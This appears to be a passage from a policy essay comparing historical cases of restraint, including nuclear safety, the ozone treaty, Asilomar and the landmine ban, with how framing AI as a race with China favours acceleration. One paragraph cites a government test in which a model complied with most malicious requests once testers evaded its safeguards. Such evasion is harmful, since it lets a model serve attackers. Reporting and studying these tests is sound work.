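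Arsenals kept growing because these agreements did not limit them. The Soviet stockpile rose from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986. This growth weakened the effect of the safety measures. If, for example, better locks and procedures halved the yearly chance of a serious mishap with each weapon while the number of weapons increased tenfold, the expected number of mishaps would be five times as high. Each side built more weapons because it feared the other, and their shared fear of accidents affected only how they looked after those weapons.

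Safety measures might have made the weapons easier to accept. In 1960 the weak control of American bombs in Europe was an argument for bringing some of them home. Adding locks addressed that concern, and by the end of the decade the United States had about 7,000 nuclear weapons there. The economist Sam Peltzman argued similarly in 1975 that drivers protected by safety equipment took more risks. Later studies have generally found that this effect cancels only part of the benefit. Nobody can measure the effect for nuclear weapons. The locks probably helped keep bombs in Europe, but most would very likely have stayed anyway because NATO's plans relied on them, and without locks they would have been more dangerous.

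### Calls that Beijing did not answer

China's distrust of such channels also rests largely on the idea that safety encourages risk. The United States and China have set up several, including a line between their presidents and regular maritime safety talks in 1998, and a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane about 110 kilometres from Hainan. The fighter pilot, Wang Wei, died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held all 24 for 11 days. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers, but for hours nobody would take his calls. Diplomats from the two governments ended the dispute with an American letter expressing regret.

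On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry said the American action had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation. Beijing had already suspended several sets of military talks in August 2022, after House speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. It agreed to restore them only at a summit in November 2023. Chinese leaders seem to regard contact as something a government earns by good behaviour, so they withdraw it in protest when American planners would most want it.

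Chinese officials object that rules for safe encounters make the encounters acceptable. At a conference in Singapore in June 2023, China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, asked why such incidents happened near China and not near other countries, and said the best way to avoid them was for foreign ships and aircraft to stay away. American officials have heard Chinese counterparts compare crisis channels to seat belts that encourage a driver to speed. On this view, American pilots may fly fewer missions if they worry about what might happen.

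The argument has some force because the United States and China are in unequal positions. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies were following each other across the world's oceans, so both benefited from rules for doing so. American planes patrol off the Chinese coast far more often than Chinese planes patrol off the American one. Rules that make patrols safer would therefore mainly help the United States, and China would give up a way to discourage them. But the uncertainty also endangers Chinese pilots, as Wang Wei's death in 2001 showed, and American patrols continued afterward. China has also accepted some rules, including a 2014 agreement on conduct when ships and aircraft meet.

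The collision and the balloon show that a government can install a hotline and leave it unanswered. Neither incident came close to starting a war, so they cannot show that an unanswered call would be disastrous. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing took up in 2026 could also go unanswered. The 1963 agreement had the same weakness, since it required each side to deliver messages but not to reply. Kosygin replied anyway, because he and Johnson both had reason to fear what would happen if they stopped talking. Contact between the United States and China has become rare even among specialists. NTI (2026), a nuclear security non-profit, brought American and Chinese experts together near Beijing in July 2026 and reported that rivalry had derailed official cooperation on nuclear security.

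## Did past precaution need a security argument at all?

The hotline, the test ban and the germ weapons ban all dealt with war, so the governments that agreed to them were bound to discuss security. Those cases therefore cannot show whether restraint depends on security arguments. Technologies that people restrained mostly for other reasons, such as preventing skin cancer, laboratory accidents or the maiming of civilians, are more useful for answering that question.

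A security argument, in the strict sense, claims that survival is at stake and asks for measures outside normal politics. Calling something a "threat" is not enough, since people also call frost a threat to the apple crop. One clear case of serious restraint without a security argument would show that such arguments are not necessary for restraint, but the case would have to be comparable. A government might not need a security argument to ban a refrigerant and still need one to ban a weapon that its generals want.

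It is harder to establish whether a security argument helped. The argument should appear before the decision, and the records should show that opposed or undecided officials changed their positions because of it. A president's claim at the signing ceremony that a treaty protects humanity is little evidence either way. The argument did harm if people used it to justify measures that worked against restraint, as secrecy did when it hid an American error about Soviet earthquakes during the test ban talks.

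Comparing success rates with and without security arguments would be misleading, because the cases that involve security arguments are probably harder to begin with. People tend to invoke survival when ordinary politics has already failed or when governments badly want the technology.

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, foams, solvents and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone. Ozone screens out much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna on research into the problem but could not agree on controls. Two months later British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica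 was thinning drastically each spring. Talks on controls began in December 1986, and the resulting protocol froze the use of CFCs at 1986 levels and then cut it by half in two stages.

Nathan Sears counted ozone as at least a partial success for humanity securitization. President Ronald Reagan did speak of humanity as a whole when he signed the ratification of the Montreal Protocol in 1988, calling the protocol a milestone for "the health and well-being of all peoples of the world" (quoted in Sunstein 2019, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*). But his government had already made its decisions by then, and the papers from the period when it was deciding use different language.

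Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, attached several of these papers to a briefing for the deputy secretary of state, *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (Benedick, 1987). One is the request for authority to negotiate, which the State Department approved in November 1986. Its drafters admitted that they could not yet say what level of emissions was safe. They recommended "an international risk management strategy": an early freeze, a scheduled reduction towards near-elimination, and regular scientific reviews that could change the schedule. This strategy, which would give a margin of safety while research continued, is almost exactly what Corry means by riskification.

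According to the same request, the officials wanted a treaty partly to spare American industry a competitive disadvantage. An environmental group had sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the settlement required the agency to make a final decision on further CFC rules by November 1987. The Clean Air Act set a low bar for regulation, requiring the EPA to act on any substance that might reasonably be expected to damage the ozone layer and endanger health. American manufacturers therefore faced rules that would not bind their foreign competitors, and their main lobby group had dropped its total opposition to controls in September 1986.

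In early 1987 opponents inside the administration tried to reopen the question. The argument took place in the Domestic Policy Council because the treaty would need domestic regulations, and the National Security Archive (2024) has published documents from the debate. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led the opponents, with support from the budget office and others who doubted the science or feared the cost. Paul Gigot, a White House aide, complained that the administration might end up allied with Germany's Green Party.

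In May the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which had been sceptical about regulation, produced a cost-benefit analysis. The council estimated that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, and that a further 30% cut would prevent another 78,700. The benefits of the first step outweighed the costs by about 100 to 1, even without counting cataracts or nonfatal cancers. The second step, which Hodel's group most wanted to stop, also seemed worth the money. Weighing lives against the price of refrigerants is the opposite of securitizing, which involves claiming that a danger is too grave for such trade-offs.

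On 1 June the secretary of state, George Shultz, wrote to the attorney general, Edwin Meese, who chaired the council. The letter mentions "the threat to the ozone layer" once, in a sentence about scientific agreement. Shultz mainly argued that the planned cuts were a prudent way to manage risk, that a retreat would embarrass the United States abroad, and that American controls without foreign ones would be the worst outcome for industry and consumers. According to a US State Department (1987) memorandum, National Security Council staff agreed that Shultz should write because they wanted to restore a credible negotiating position.

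On 18 June Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." Six days later he initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. The National Security Archive calls his change of mind something of a mystery and suggests that Shultz, the economists and the weakness of conservatives during the Iran-Contra scandal all contributed. TIME mentions the president's surgery for skin cancer. The White House deliberately did not publicise the decision, so it lacked the audience that a securitizing move needs.

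The main evidence that the Montreal Protocol was an emergency response is the Antarctic ozone hole. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* lists the hole among the catalysts for action on a "shared crisis", and Goodman and Bogart, in *The Negotiations Leading to the 1987 Montreal Protocol*, write that it prompted the Reagan administration to intensify its talks with industry and other governments. But according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the evidence that CFCs caused the hole came after the protocol was signed. In Senate testimony, Benedick (2005) described the treaty as preventive action against "speculative future dangers" and denied that it was a response to harmful events. He had an interest in making the diplomats look far-sighted, but the 1987 papers support him. The hole may still have influenced newspapers and senators. In early June the Senate voted 80 to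 2 for a cut of at least half, and Shultz used that kind of pressure as an argument in his letter.

Alarm probably mattered more afterwards. The Senate approved the protocol on 14 March 1988, and a day later a panel of scientists reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere. Within two weeks DuPont, the largest manufacturer, said it would stop making CFCs, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out entirely. Andersen, Rockström and colleagues (2025), in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, credit the treaty with keeping the Earth from going further beyond "planetary boundaries", but Johan Rockström and others introduced that framework only in 2009.

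A defender of Sears could reply that banning useful chemicals on the strength of a theory was itself an extraordinary measure. The ban would pass Floyd's loose test for securitization, but so would most public health law. People could also have made a fuller security argument about ozone, and some did treat such environmental deaths as a human security issue. Hough, who writes on ecological security, finds that this approach pleased neither conservatives, who wanted to keep the word "security" for military matters, nor many ecologists, who feared that soldiers would take over.

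Ordinary politics clearly made it easier to compromise in the negotiations. Hodel's department and the White House science office wanted mandatory verification, votes weighted by production, and membership for nearly all potential producers, conditions that resemble Baruch's in 1946. Benedick thought their sponsors were trying to prevent an agreement, and he advised treating the conditions as desirable but not essential. He could do so because a country that cheated would sell some extra refrigerant, not gain a bomb as it would have under Baruch's plan. The administration still made one such demand late in the process. A week before the signing, the Los Angeles Times' *Spraying Doom on a Good Effort* (1987) complained that Washington was endangering the treaty by insisting that more of the world's producers ratify before it took effect.

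China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol until richer countries agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help pay to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals. Both joined within two years. The usual rival explanations for the protocol's success are cheap substitutes and agreement among scientists. The explanation based on cheap substitutes fits China and India better than any appeal to the survival of humanity.

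### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to that of another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and on joining the DNA of animal viruses to that of bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but researchers seem to have complied.

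About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume the research. They agreed to match safeguards to the estimated hazard. Low-risk experiments needed only careful laboratory practice, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms or a strain of bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. Participants thought a few experiments should not be done yet. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, made a version of this scheme a condition of its grants in June 1976.

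This was risk politics again, and the participants had practical reasons for it. Lawyers at the meeting warned they could face ruinous claims if an experiment hurt someone, and many participants feared Congress would write stricter rules if they wrote none. CFC manufacturers later backed an international treaty out of a similar fear of American law.

The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda, which kept the discussion short and technical. One argument for leaving out weapons was that the Biological Weapons Convention was due to take effect the following month. Soviet scientists attended while their government was setting up Biopreparat, whose researchers later used the new techniques to make germs that resisted antibiotics. The safeguards agreed at the meeting covered accidents but not a state's deliberate misuse of gene splicing.

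A security argument probably would not have filled the gap. Soviet delegates could not have discussed a secret programme, and if American defence officials had taken an interest, they might well have classified some of the research. Asilomar's success would also be hard to copy, because researchers gave up only some months of work and a funding agency could discipline most of them by withholding money. The hazards they feared did not appear, so the agency relaxed its rules from 1978. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that people will take precautions without being told that survival is at stake, but it does not show that the precautions averted a disaster.

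### Lasers and landmines

Armed forces had little stake in refrigerants or gut bacteria, but they did have a stake in the two weapons that governments banned in the 1990s. Campaigners against both weapons tried to move the discussion away from military need.

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue of lasers that would blind soldiers. The International Committee of the Red Cross then brought together eye specialists, psychologists and military lawyers to consider what permanent blindness does to a person and whether a weapon that causes it breaks an old rule of war against needless suffering. The United States was developing such lasers and at first opposed a ban. In September 1995 the Pentagon renounced weapons designed to blind permanently, and a month later governments meeting in Vienna adopted a treaty against them. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council have joined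 it, the United States last, in 2009.

Military interest also favoured the laser ban. The likely victims were soldiers, the weapons were small enough to spread, and a Chinese company was offering a portable one at arms fairs in 1995. The treaty let armed forces keep the lasers they relied on for measuring distances and guiding bombs, and it allows lasers that dazzle temporarily. The humanitarian argument mattered because it started the process, but armed forces had to give up very little.

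Anti-personnel mines were different because armies had planted millions of them. Six charities started an international campaign in 1992, and its most persuasive speakers were surgeons, mine clearers and people who had lost limbs. They described mines as a danger to farmers and children that lasted long after a war. This was a form of desecuritization because it took the question away from the people responsible for judging a weapon's value to national defence. Campaigners also addressed military opinion. In 1996 the Red Cross published a study by a retired British officer which argued that mines had been less useful in past wars than soldiers supposed.

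The existing talks on landmines worked by consensus, so any major military power could block a ban, and in 1996 they produced only weak limits. Canada then invited willing governments to write a complete ban within about a year. At the final negotiations the United States asked for changes, including an exception for Korea, and the other governments refused. They signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and both Koreas also stayed out. Britain, France and more than 150 other countries joined.

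The great powers therefore lacked the consensus that Sears thought decisive. The treaty still had a considerable effect. Members destroyed tens of millions of stored mines, the legal trade nearly stopped, and recorded casualties fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013. Even the United States largely stopped using mines.

After Russia invaded Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the treaty, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. Each cited the military danger from Russia. Finland had joined only in 2012, and its view of Russia had changed since then, though presumably not its view of what mines do to civilians. In all five countries, national security arguments outweighed the humanitarian case for restraint. Whether those governments were wrong is a separate question, since the Russian military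 threat is real.

### Peace as an alternative

The mine campaigners avoided talk of security by pointing to the injured. Timo Kivimäki, a peace researcher, instead proposes a different way to talk about the enemy. In *Is Securitisation a Natural and Useful Response to Existential Threats?* (2025), he explains "peacification", which means treating an existential threat as a problem in a relationship. Security belongs to somebody, so a leader who speaks of it must say who is to be safe and usually from whom. The leader then looks for ways to change the other side's behaviour by force or deterrence, and compromise starts to look like surrender. No country can have peace alone, so a leader who speaks of peace has a reason to consider how both sides provoke each other. Kivimäki lists arms control among the methods that follow.

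To test whether this is naive, he counted words in the public papers of American presidents for each of 252 months, starting in 1993. He used the share of the word "peace" to measure one framing and the share of "security" to measure the other, and compared these with deaths in countries where the United States was fighting. He measured success as the average monthly deaths in the three years before an operation minus the average during it. In his example, a conflict that killed 10,000 people a month before the Americans came and 6,000 a month while they were there scores 4,000 for every month of the operation.

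Success correlated positively with talk of peace (0.38) and negatively with talk of security (−0.45). The ratio of the two words had the strongest correlation, at 0.49, and accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the score. The results hardly changed when he compared each month's words with the next month's score.

Kivimäki does not claim to have shown causation, and there are good reasons for caution. Presidents talk about security more when a war is going badly. In his own figures, talk of protecting people by force follows violence more often than it precedes it. The statistical significance is also weaker than it looks, because every month of an operation receives the same score, so a long war supplies dozens of data points that amount to a single observation. The word counts are also rough proxies. One of the speeches he quotes as an example of security thinking contains the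 line "American military strength is the key to preserving peace", which adds to the count for peace.

The study shows that presidents vary in how they describe violent threats, but it doesn't support the view that security talk works best. Kivimäki excludes pandemics and environmental damage because nobody can make peace with the environment. His idea therefore applies to a dangerous technology only in relations with a rival who is also building it. Kennedy's June 1963 speech came close to this idea, though he also appealed to American security.

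### The cases together

Climate change fits poorly into a single row of the table of older cases, because people disagree about who is in danger and from what. McDonald (2018), in *Climate change and security*, finds that different versions of the security argument have encouraged policies as different as national adaptation and global emission cuts.

| Case | Main framing | Referent object | Measure adopted | Great-power participation |
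|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of atomic energy, 1946 | Danger to civilisation, then rivalry | Humanity, then each nation | None | No agreement |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | Soviet threat, over appeals for humanity | The United States | Development | Soviet Union built one too |
| Test ban, 1963 | Shared danger, plus national advantage | Humanity and the nation | Ban on all but underground tests | US, Soviet Union, Britain; not France or China |
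| Accidental war, from 1963 | Shared danger of a mistake | Both countries | Hotline, notices, naval rules | US and Soviet Union |
| Nonproliferation, 1968 | Danger from new nuclear states | The superpowers and their alliances | Inspections, later export controls | US, Soviet Union, Britain; France and China joined in 1992 |
| Germ weapons, 1972 | Uncontrollable and of little military use | Humanity and the nation | Full ban without inspection | US, Britain, Soviet Union, which cheated |
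| Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Laboratory hazard | Researchers and the public | Pause, then graded safeguards | No treaty; national rules |
| Ozone, 1987 | Health risk weighed against cost | Human health and ecosystems | Scheduled cuts, later a phase-out | US, Soviet Union, Western Europe; China joined in 1991 |
| Climate change, from the 1990s | Mixed | Nations, humanity or ecosystems | Emission targets, adaptation | Kyoto targets never bound the US or China |
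| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Needless suffering | Soldiers and civilians | Ban before wide use | All five permanent members |
| Landmines, 1997 | Harm to civilians | Civilians | Full ban | Britain and France; not US, Russia or China |
| Iraq, 2003 | Enemy government with weapons | The US and its allies | Invasion | US and Britain; opposed by Russia, China and France |

The table's rows on recombinant DNA, ozone, lasers and mines show that precaution does not always need a security argument, but not that it does better without one. If the four cases had been picked at random and each had an even chance of success whatever argument was made, all four would still succeed one time in sixteen. They were picked because they are well-known successes, which makes the evidence weaker still.

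Military value seems to explain more of the table than framing does. No row shows the great powers all giving up a weapon that their armed forces thought important, whether the argument was about humanity, the nation or injured children. But this pattern depends on the choice of rows. It would be considerably weaker if the table included the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap all their land-based intermediate-range missiles, more than 2,600 of them. The rows are also not independent, since the hotline and the test ban both followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

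The coding is also open to argument. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) argues that every attempt to securitize nuclear weapons or climate change on behalf of humanity has failed, while Sears counted nonproliferation as at least a partial success. It also criticizes scholars for neglecting the failures, a neglect that matters as much for ordinary politics as for security arguments. Doctors warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s, nobody treated it as a question of national survival, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021. Slow failures like this produce no famous treaty, so a list made up mostly of treaties and crises makes precaution without a security argument look easier than it is.

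## How does calling AI a race with China favour acceleration?

In 1949 Gordon Dean told Truman that renouncing the hydrogen bomb would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. Many American officials and executives now make a similar argument about AI and China. Race framing means presenting AI chiefly as a contest that one's own country must win against a rival. It goes further than ordinary competition, in which rivals can still accept limits on a technology, as carmakers do under common safety rules.

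### From a warning to a government plan

In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world". *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, examined the dangers of both talking about a race and running one, including cutting corners on safety and a higher risk of conflict. It also considered ways to describe AI that would encourage collaboration. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, similarly argued that falling behind was less dangerous for countries than believing in a race, because that belief pushed everyone to deploy unsafe systems.

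Companies had already used the idea to seek public money and argue against restrictions. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep pace. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. One official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

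In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo writes that policymakers in 2021 and 2022 were looking for ways to stop anyone misusing advanced AI, but their concern then narrowed to China as the country that might misuse it or reach AGI first. The October 2022 export controls on chips resulted from this shift. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

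President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the day he returned to office in January 2025. That July he introduced the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) by calling "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance a national security imperative. The White House announced the plan by saying "America is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. By September 2026 Trump had shortened the idea to "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote.

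### The case for being ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for winning the race in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series published in June 2024. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and improve quickly until they far surpassed people. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he explains what he thought this meant for relations with China.

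Aschenbrenner started with military power. In the Gulf War of 1991, an American-led coalition 20 to 30 years ahead in technology defeated the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost perhaps 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner thought that superintelligent systems doing weapons research could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be just as decisive. Such a lead might even defeat nuclear deterrence, if swarms of tiny drones could find and sabotage an enemy's missiles and submarines.

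Aschenbrenner feared this power most in a dictatorship. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order. Obedient robots and automated surveillance would remove that check, and a ruling party that had them might never lose power. He denied assuming that Western values were right. He said he did not know which values were right, so he wanted to preserve societies that can experiment and correct their errors.

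His argument about safety matters most for restraint, because it treats moving faster as a way to be careful. He thought the leading country might have to slow down at a critical moment, perhaps for six months, to be sure it could control its systems. A country 24 months ahead could do this and still be 18 months ahead, but a country two months ahead would end up four months behind, so its government would probably not risk it.

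Aschenbrenner called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that by the time both governments took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it, they would also see that a delay of months could leave them behind for good, and that either could break the treaty and win before the other caught up. He wanted a coalition of democracies to get well ahead and then enforce safety rules on everyone else, as he believed the United States had done with nuclear weapons.

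A more recent version of this argument, Anthropic's *2028* (2026), calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months for the United States and its allies. Anthropic expects that a close race would push companies to release models without careful testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used a common method of evading safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic stands to gain from weaker Chinese competitors, and the US government is a party to the rivalry. Still, a gap that wide is unlikely to be due entirely to how the test was done.

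A lead protects people only if the government that holds it is willing to give some of it up. Officials who believe that every month of lead keeps the nation safe will find it hard to give up six. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was not close to building one, yet the work continued at full speed, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience.

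The nuclear precedent also fits Aschenbrenner's plan badly. The American monopoly produced no international control, and the Nonproliferation Treaty came only when the Soviet Union had a large arsenal and could help to enforce it. If Chinese leaders accepted his claim that an American superintelligence could disarm them, they would also have a reason to attack before it existed. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, but as Rendall and colleagues point out, even unfounded fears of a first strike can make governments quick to launch in a crisis.

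### How danger becomes a reason for speed

Race framing changes who people think is in danger and from whom, and the remedies they propose change as a result. People who adopt it can still think AI is dangerous, as Aschenbrenner plainly does.

Calling AI a race with China makes the nation, or an alliance of nations, the thing to protect instead of humanity. The 2023 statement on AI risk warned of extinction, which threatens every country, whereas Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. One critic, who applied Sears's theory to *Situational Awareness*, counted 31 uses of "national security" and 6 of "humanity". The critic also found that three of the essay's seven uses of "existential" referred to a race with China and only one clearly meant AI's danger to the human species.

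Such counts only roughly measure emphasis. "National security" is a stock phrase that also names a part of the government, while a writer can refer to humanity as "the world" or "mankind". Without counts from similar essays, nobody can say whether 31 is a lot. The counts also don't show why the nation comes first. Aschenbrenner wanted American leadership partly to prevent humanity's self-destruction, so he saw protecting the nation as the way to protect everyone. The sequence matters more than the vocabulary, because he would leave measures for humanity's sake until after an American victory, much as Truman left restraint until after an agreement on international control.

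Calling AI a race also makes a rival government, rather than the technology, the main threat. The investor Marc Andreessen, arguing against safety regulation, wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance with it. In its March 2025 submission to the public consultation on the Action Plan, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Transformer's article counts more than 30 mentions of China in the submission. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further in 2026, writing that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. On that definition, selling more American AI could count as improving safety.

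Calling AI a race with China treats China as the threat, which makes delay look dangerous. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this doctrine the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its adherents believe each extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight, so the country should win first and regulate afterwards. People who sincerely fear AI can reason this way. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress in 2023 that AI posed extraordinarily grave threats to national security within two to three years, and also that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. Both claims may be true. Together they imply that the more dangerous AI becomes, the more reason a country has to keep going, which is the opposite of what Oppenheimer's committee concluded about the hydrogen bomb.

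If AI is a race with China, regulation looks like a concession to the enemy. Announcing a hearing in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In policy submissions, OpenAI argued that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal rules to override state laws on the most advanced models. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, ran a website warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". People who want to talk to China have also drawn suspicion. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international cooperation, the head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, said Sanders was walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

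The White House adopted part of this programme. According to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, the Action Plan put the federal budget office in charge of an effort to "identify, revise, or repeal regulations" that get in the way of AI. But the plan also provided for evaluating the risks of the most advanced models. Anthropic and OpenAI had both asked for government help with security testing. Under race framing, officials can still look for dangers that an enemy might exploit, but it is much harder for them to justify holding back a model when no enemy is involved.

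### How persuasive the argument has been

Many people have cited the race with China to argue against regulation, but that does not prove the argument changed any decisions. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he said it singled out the largest models without considering how risky their uses were. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Its supporters ran advertisements with the line "we can't let China get the upper hand", quoted in Lawfare, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Fear of China did not outweigh senators' other concerns, which included protecting children and their own states' laws.

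The argument can also support opposing policies. Anthropic wants tighter export controls so that America wins, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world. OpenAI cited China when it asked for faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". This suggests that some speakers chose their policy before they invoked China. Aschenbrenner also has a financial interest, because soon after publishing his essays he started an investment fund that mainly buys into energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. None of this makes his argument wrong, but companies and investors have a reason to repeat it whether or not it is right.

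It is unclear how much race framing changes ordinary voters' views. A direct test would randomly give some people the race argument and others an argument about shared danger, then ask them all about the same regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in several countries, did not vary the wording in this way, but it does show existing opinion. Respondents who considered AI riskier preferred safety over innovation more strongly. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation to national regulation, while Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. Support for international regulation was therefore relatively weak in the two countries whose governments would have to make an agreement. Race framing may have contributed to that, but people in a leading country could also prefer national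 rules because they expect to write them.

The link between perceived risk and support for safety also does not show what effect a security argument would have. Someone who sees AI as riskier because of China could want more American AI as a result. The survey measured perceived risk in general, so it cannot separate fear of the technology from fear of whoever owns it.

### Would fewer rules produce a lead?

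Abiri accepts, for the sake of argument, that national security should come first, and asks whether deregulation would serve it. He identifies three assumptions behind the Regulation Sacrifice, all of which must hold: that a lead lasts, that rules cause serious delay, and that being first improves security more than hasty deployment harms it.

Abiri has the most evidence on how long leads last. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times China's computing capacity for AI and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the narrowing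 to cheaper training, published models, researchers who change jobs, and theft.

These figures probably exaggerate the convergence. Scores on an old test bunch together as every model approaches full marks, and Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that American models were still at least several months ahead. It attributes China's progress partly to smuggled or rented chips and to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If so, governments could make the lead last longer by closing those routes, which would be a reason for better enforcement and security, not for lighter safety rules.

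Aschenbrenner's better reply is that a lead need not last if it comes at the right moment. If AI systems can improve their successors within months, a rival who needs six months to catch up may be too late. Abiri's evidence comes from a period when progress was slower than that. The disagreement therefore depends on whether AI would improve faster at the critical point than rivals could copy it, and nobody has yet observed that point. A rival who stole the model itself would be only days behind, and Aschenbrenner himself thought that poor security in American laboratories made such theft likely.

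Abiri's argument about delay relies mostly on evidence from other industries. Reviews of environmental regulation find that it generally has small effects on competitiveness and can encourage innovation, and he expects clear AI rules to work similarly by reducing uncertainty for companies. That is a fair answer to complaints about paperwork and disclosure, but it is less convincing for the stricter measures that catastrophic risk might require. A rule that can stop an unsafe model must sometimes cause a real delay, so advocates of serious restraint cannot honestly promise to avoid one.

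Abiri rejects the third assumption because he thinks hasty deployment creates dangers of its own. Without safeguards, he argues, AI would soon help adversaries with hacking and propaganda, later help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually lead countries to deploy systems that nobody can control. These dangers would also reach the country that won the race. Anthropic worries about the same things but thinks a lead would make them easier to manage. The two therefore disagree mainly about whether a government that had got ahead by treating speed as safety would then change its mind.

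### Is there a race?

Even some advocates of winning the AI race with China doubt that it has a finish line. Anthropic says that the word "race" gives a false impression, and expects a continuing contest for advantage. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that compare AI with nuclear technology and finds broad agreement that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. Militaries may still be in an arms race over AI weapons.

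Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China, conclude that China is not racing towards AGI specifically. They say that most influential Chinese policy advisers do not think AGI is imminent, and that Chinese leaders have not made it a national priority. The government's main AI programme, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for AGI. Transformer's article adds that Beijing has not moved to concentrate the country's computing power, as a state-led AGI project would require. In the People's Daily, China's economic planners compared AI to electricity and the steam engine.

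Chinese laboratories are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, but their companies have much less money for it than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think it will require machines that act in the physical world.

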